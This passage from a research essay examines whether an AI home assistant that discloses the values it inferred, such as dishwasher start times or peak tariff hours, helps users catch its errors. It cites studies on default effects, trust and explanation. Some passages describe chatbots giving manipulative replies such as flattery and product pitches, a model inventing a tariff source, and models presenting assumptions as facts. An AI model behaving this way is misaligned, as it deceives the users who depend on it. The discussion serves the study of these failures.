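| What participants could change | Calibrated trust in the plan | Calibrated trust in the execution | Correct results |
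|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 66% | 54% |
| The tool calls | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| The plan | 50% | 64% | 47% |
| Both | 50% | 65% | 56% |

The figures for trust in the execution leave out tasks where a participant's edits had made the plan worse. None of the differences between these overall averages was significant, nor were the differences in how much participants said they trusted the agent.

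Half the plans had faults, so someone who trusted every plan would score 50%, and participants came close to doing that. Those who could not change anything trusted 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the faulty ones on average, so W was about 0.01. He and colleagues suggest that the faulty plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

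This measure is somewhat harsh. On a credit-card task, the agent produced the correct result 78% of the time despite a faulty plan, so people who trusted that plan were often right about the outcome. This was not true of the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. Among participants who could change nothing, the result was wrong every time, yet only 11% distrusted the plan. After the execution, 48% distrusted the result. Participants evidently learned more from the outcome than from the plan, although about half still missed the error.

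Involvement helped when people could recognise and fix a mistake. Allowing participants to edit the currency plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, checking the tool calls raised success from 6% to 23%. But participants also damaged good plans. When they could edit the plan for the alarms but not the tool calls, success fell from 95% to 75%. Involvement also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

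Even when the plan was good, the final result was wrong in 235 of 717 cases. In 48.9% of those failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in at least one wrong parameter. A user who approves "set an alarm for Thursday evening" has not necessarily approved the exact time the agent sets, which is another reason to take the disclosed values from the executed call rather than from the plan.

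The results also affect the earlier oven calculation, in which a wrong time was 50 times as bad as a question. If disclosure would lead only 14% of users to catch a wrong time, the same share that distrusted the faulty plans, the assistant should ask when it is less than 98% sure and otherwise act silently. Under the earlier assumptions, acting and disclosing is worthwhile only if more than about 20% of users would catch the error. The real share is probably higher than 14% for an oven time, which is much easier to check than a plan with more than ten steps, but it may not be for peak hours.

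### Knowing that a value is a default

An inferred value is like a default because it stays in place unless the user changes it. Experiments in which people are told that a value is a default therefore give some idea of whether they choose differently when they know someone else chose first.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical instructions for medical care at the end of life. The article gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another. Each participant received a form with answers already selected, which favoured comfort for some and prolonging life for others. The researchers told half the participants about the defaults before they filled in the form and the other half afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing selected. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments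 such as dialysis.

| When people chose | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| After a warning about the default | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Again, after learning about it late | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning weakened the default's effect but did not remove it. Among warned participants, the effect was statistically significant when averaged across the five treatments, but in only one treatment individually. The researchers also told participants that others had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to see the default answers as advice. A user may well take an assistant's choice of 30% brightness as a recommendation, so disclosure might weaken its effect even less than the warning did.

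People with firm views ignored the defaults. When the form asked about the overall goal of their care, more than three quarters chose comfort, whichever answer was already selected. Similarly, someone who always watches films in near darkness will change a lamp the assistant has set to 30%, whether or not the assistant announces the setting.

Disclosure can also affect what people think of whoever set the default. *Ethically deployed defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) reports seven experiments in which disclosure did not make defaults less influential. In one, described in The Conversation's *Default choices have big impact*, the default made people more likely to get either a healthy or an indulgent drink, and those who knew this made the same choices as those who didn't. Across these experiments, people judged a default to be fairer when they knew the intention behind it, and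 they were more interested in dealing again with someone who had been open about it.

Other studies mostly agree that disclosure does little to weaken a default. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) tested a default contribution to climate protection and concluded that a default can be transparent and still work. They found no evidence that people resisted because they felt pushed, although in a working version of the paper they call the results on disclosing the default's influence "somewhat inconclusive". *Transparency effects on policy compliance* and *Transparent by choice* report that disclosure can make people more likely to follow a default. The review *Transparency and nudging* disputes the general conclusion that transparency makes no difference, and points out that nearly all the studies tested it by adding an explicit message.

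Disclosure could improve an assistant's reputation without improving users' decisions. This does no harm if users are told about the 30% brightness, think well of the assistant and leave the light alone. But if they are told about the wrong peak hours and leave those unchanged too, they keep paying too much and think better of the assistant that chose those hours.

*Ethically Deployed Defaults* attributes the lasting influence of a default to how it directs attention to the reasons for choosing it. Asking people whether they preferred the default or the alternative reduced this influence. A home assistant could do this for a lamp by asking, "Dim or nearly dark?" The method doesn't work for a factual value such as peak hours.

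### How much to explain

An assistant can explain too much. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), studied 103 people in an online course where students graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade to allow for harsh or careless graders. Everyone saw their final grade. About a third, chosen at random, also read how the algorithm worked, and another group read this and saw the individual grades and adjustments. Participants then answered questions about fairness, accuracy, understanding and trust in their peers, and Kizilcec combined the answers into a score from 0 to 6.

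| What people saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm worked | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of this, plus the individual grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Without an explanation, disappointed people trusted the system much less than satisfied people did. A short explanation of the procedure removed this difference, but the extra figures brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the figures either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing grade.

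With the short explanation, average trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed people and 0.48 points lower among satisfied people. Both differences helped close the gap, though the second may be due to chance. The averages come from small groups, since only 30 to 39 people saw each version. The study measured how much trust people felt but did not test whether they trusted accurate grades more than inaccurate ones, so the short explanation may have reassured them without making their trust more warranted.

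An assistant faces a similar situation when a user comes into the kitchen at 22:00 and finds the dishwasher still full of dirty plates. It can give the reason in one sentence by saying, "I'm waiting for the cheaper rate at 23:00." Reading out the price for every half hour might only remind the user that the plates are still dirty. However, this is an analogy from essay grades, and some users on a variable tariff would want the prices.

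Seeing results may increase trust more than explanations do. In the prediction task in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, making a model's reasoning easier to interpret did not robustly increase trust, while feedback on outcomes had a larger and more reliable effect. Neither improved people's performance much. For a dishwasher, an assistant with access to the household's meter and tariff could give feedback on outcomes by reporting each month how many cycles ran at the peak price.

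### When people trust too much

Disclosure also depends on users being willing to believe that the assistant may be wrong. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about manipulative chatbot replies. For each of eleven situations, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. They often noticed obvious cases. For example, 31 of the 34 objected when a user with smart lights asked which colour would help them sleep and the reply added products to buy.

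A few participants overlooked odd behaviour because they trusted the system or doubted themselves. When a chatbot flattered a user about their intelligence, one participant, who reported knowing very little about AI, said, "I would immediately assume that the AI is right." Another took a possibly biased suggestion as objective fact. Others felt something was strange but assumed such systems just work that way. A user with the same attitude might hear "I'm assuming your peak rate ends at 21:00" and conclude that the assistant must have a good reason for assuming this.

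Participants' preferences also didn't reliably reflect their judgement. After recognising a reply as manipulative, participants still preferred it in 57 of 310 cases, for instance because it was comforting or convenient. The study used written situations about manipulation, so it can't show how often people would miss a wrong start time.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how encountering false output affected their trust. Among those who used language models, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust was not always excessive, since some people had been sceptical from the start. But two participants apparently lost trust only when they saw an example of a false answer in the survey, and one of them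 had relied on the model for many summaries.

About half the users said they checked answers selectively, 38% said they always checked, and 11% said they never did. Some adjusted their checking to the stakes, which warranted trust requires when nobody has time to check everything. But these are self-reports, and Ryser and colleagues found that they were not always consistent. Some users said they verified everything but admitted accepting summaries without question.

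### Naming where a value came from

A fifth of the participants in that survey wanted language models to cite their sources consistently. Citing a source for a brightness setting adds little, because the user can judge 30% by looking at the light. A source helps mainly when the value comes from the assistant's memory. If the assistant says "the same as last Friday", the user learns that it has kept a record and can correct that record if last Friday was unusual.

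For the dishwasher, the source of the peak hours matters more than the hours themselves, because a user who can't tell whether "16:00 to 21:00" is correct may still be able to check where it came from.

| What the assistant says | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|
| "The dishwasher will start at 21:00." | Decide whether the time is convenient |
| "Your peak hours are 16:00 to 21:00." | Spot an error, if they already know the tariff |
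| "I assumed you're on PG&E's E-TOU-C plan and used its March 2026 prices." | Compare the plan with a bill and notice that the prices may be old |
| "I don't know your plan, so I used hours that are common in California." | Recognise a guess and supply the plan |

The last two replies can give the same start time, but they deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose 200 households ask for the cheap rate. The assistant looks up the tariff for 140 of them and gets 7 wrong, and it guesses for the other 60 and gets 30 wrong. If every reply sounds the same, households can't tell who should check, and 60 checks at random would find about 11 of the 37 errors. If the assistant says which values are guesses and those 60 households check, they find 30. These numbers are invented, but they show how naming the source can raise W without making the assistant more accurate.

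Naming a source helps only if the source is real. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Their trust typically fell only after they checked the references. A language model that invents a tariff page to support its guess would therefore do more harm than one that names no source. The software that looked up the tariff should supply the name and date, and if it looked nothing up, the assistant should say so. Some models can't be relied on to do this unprompted, since they often presented assumptions as facts in the AGENTHABIT tests.

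### What nobody has isolated

None of these studies varied only whether people were told about a value that an assistant had inferred.

| Study | What differed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Peña-Cáceres et al. | Nothing in the main study, as everyone received explanations | Liking |
| He and colleagues | Whether people could change the plan or the calls | Felt trust, warranted trust and results |
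| Loewenstein and colleagues | Whether people learned about a default before or after choosing | Choices |
| Steffel and colleagues | Whether people knew about a default | Choices and perceived fairness |
| Kizilcec | How much people read about their grade | Felt trust |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether a reply was manipulative | Recognition and preference |
| Ryser and colleagues | Nothing, as this was a survey | Reported trust and checking |

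The earlier group chat experiment with personal details doesn't answer this question, because it varied what the agent knew and when it needed approval. The default experiments come closest, and they support the prediction that disclosure will make an assistant seem fairer while most users keep the value it chose. But the defaults in those studies were meant to influence a choice, whereas an assistant usually infers a value such as brightness because it needs one. Those defaults also had no factually correct answer, unlike peak hours. The plan experiment is the best evidence that people can read a plausible mistake without noticing it, but all its participants saw the plan, so it can't show how they would have judged the agent without seeing one.

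Researchers could test this directly by giving three groups of users the same assistant and the same start times, some of them wrong. They would tell the first group nothing about the peak hours, the second group the hours, and the third group the hours and their source. They would then compare how often each group corrected wrong times and changed right ones. If 14% of people caught an error in one group and 30% in another, the researchers would need roughly 100 people per group, each given one wrong time, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To test brightness settings, they would first have to ask each person what they wanted.
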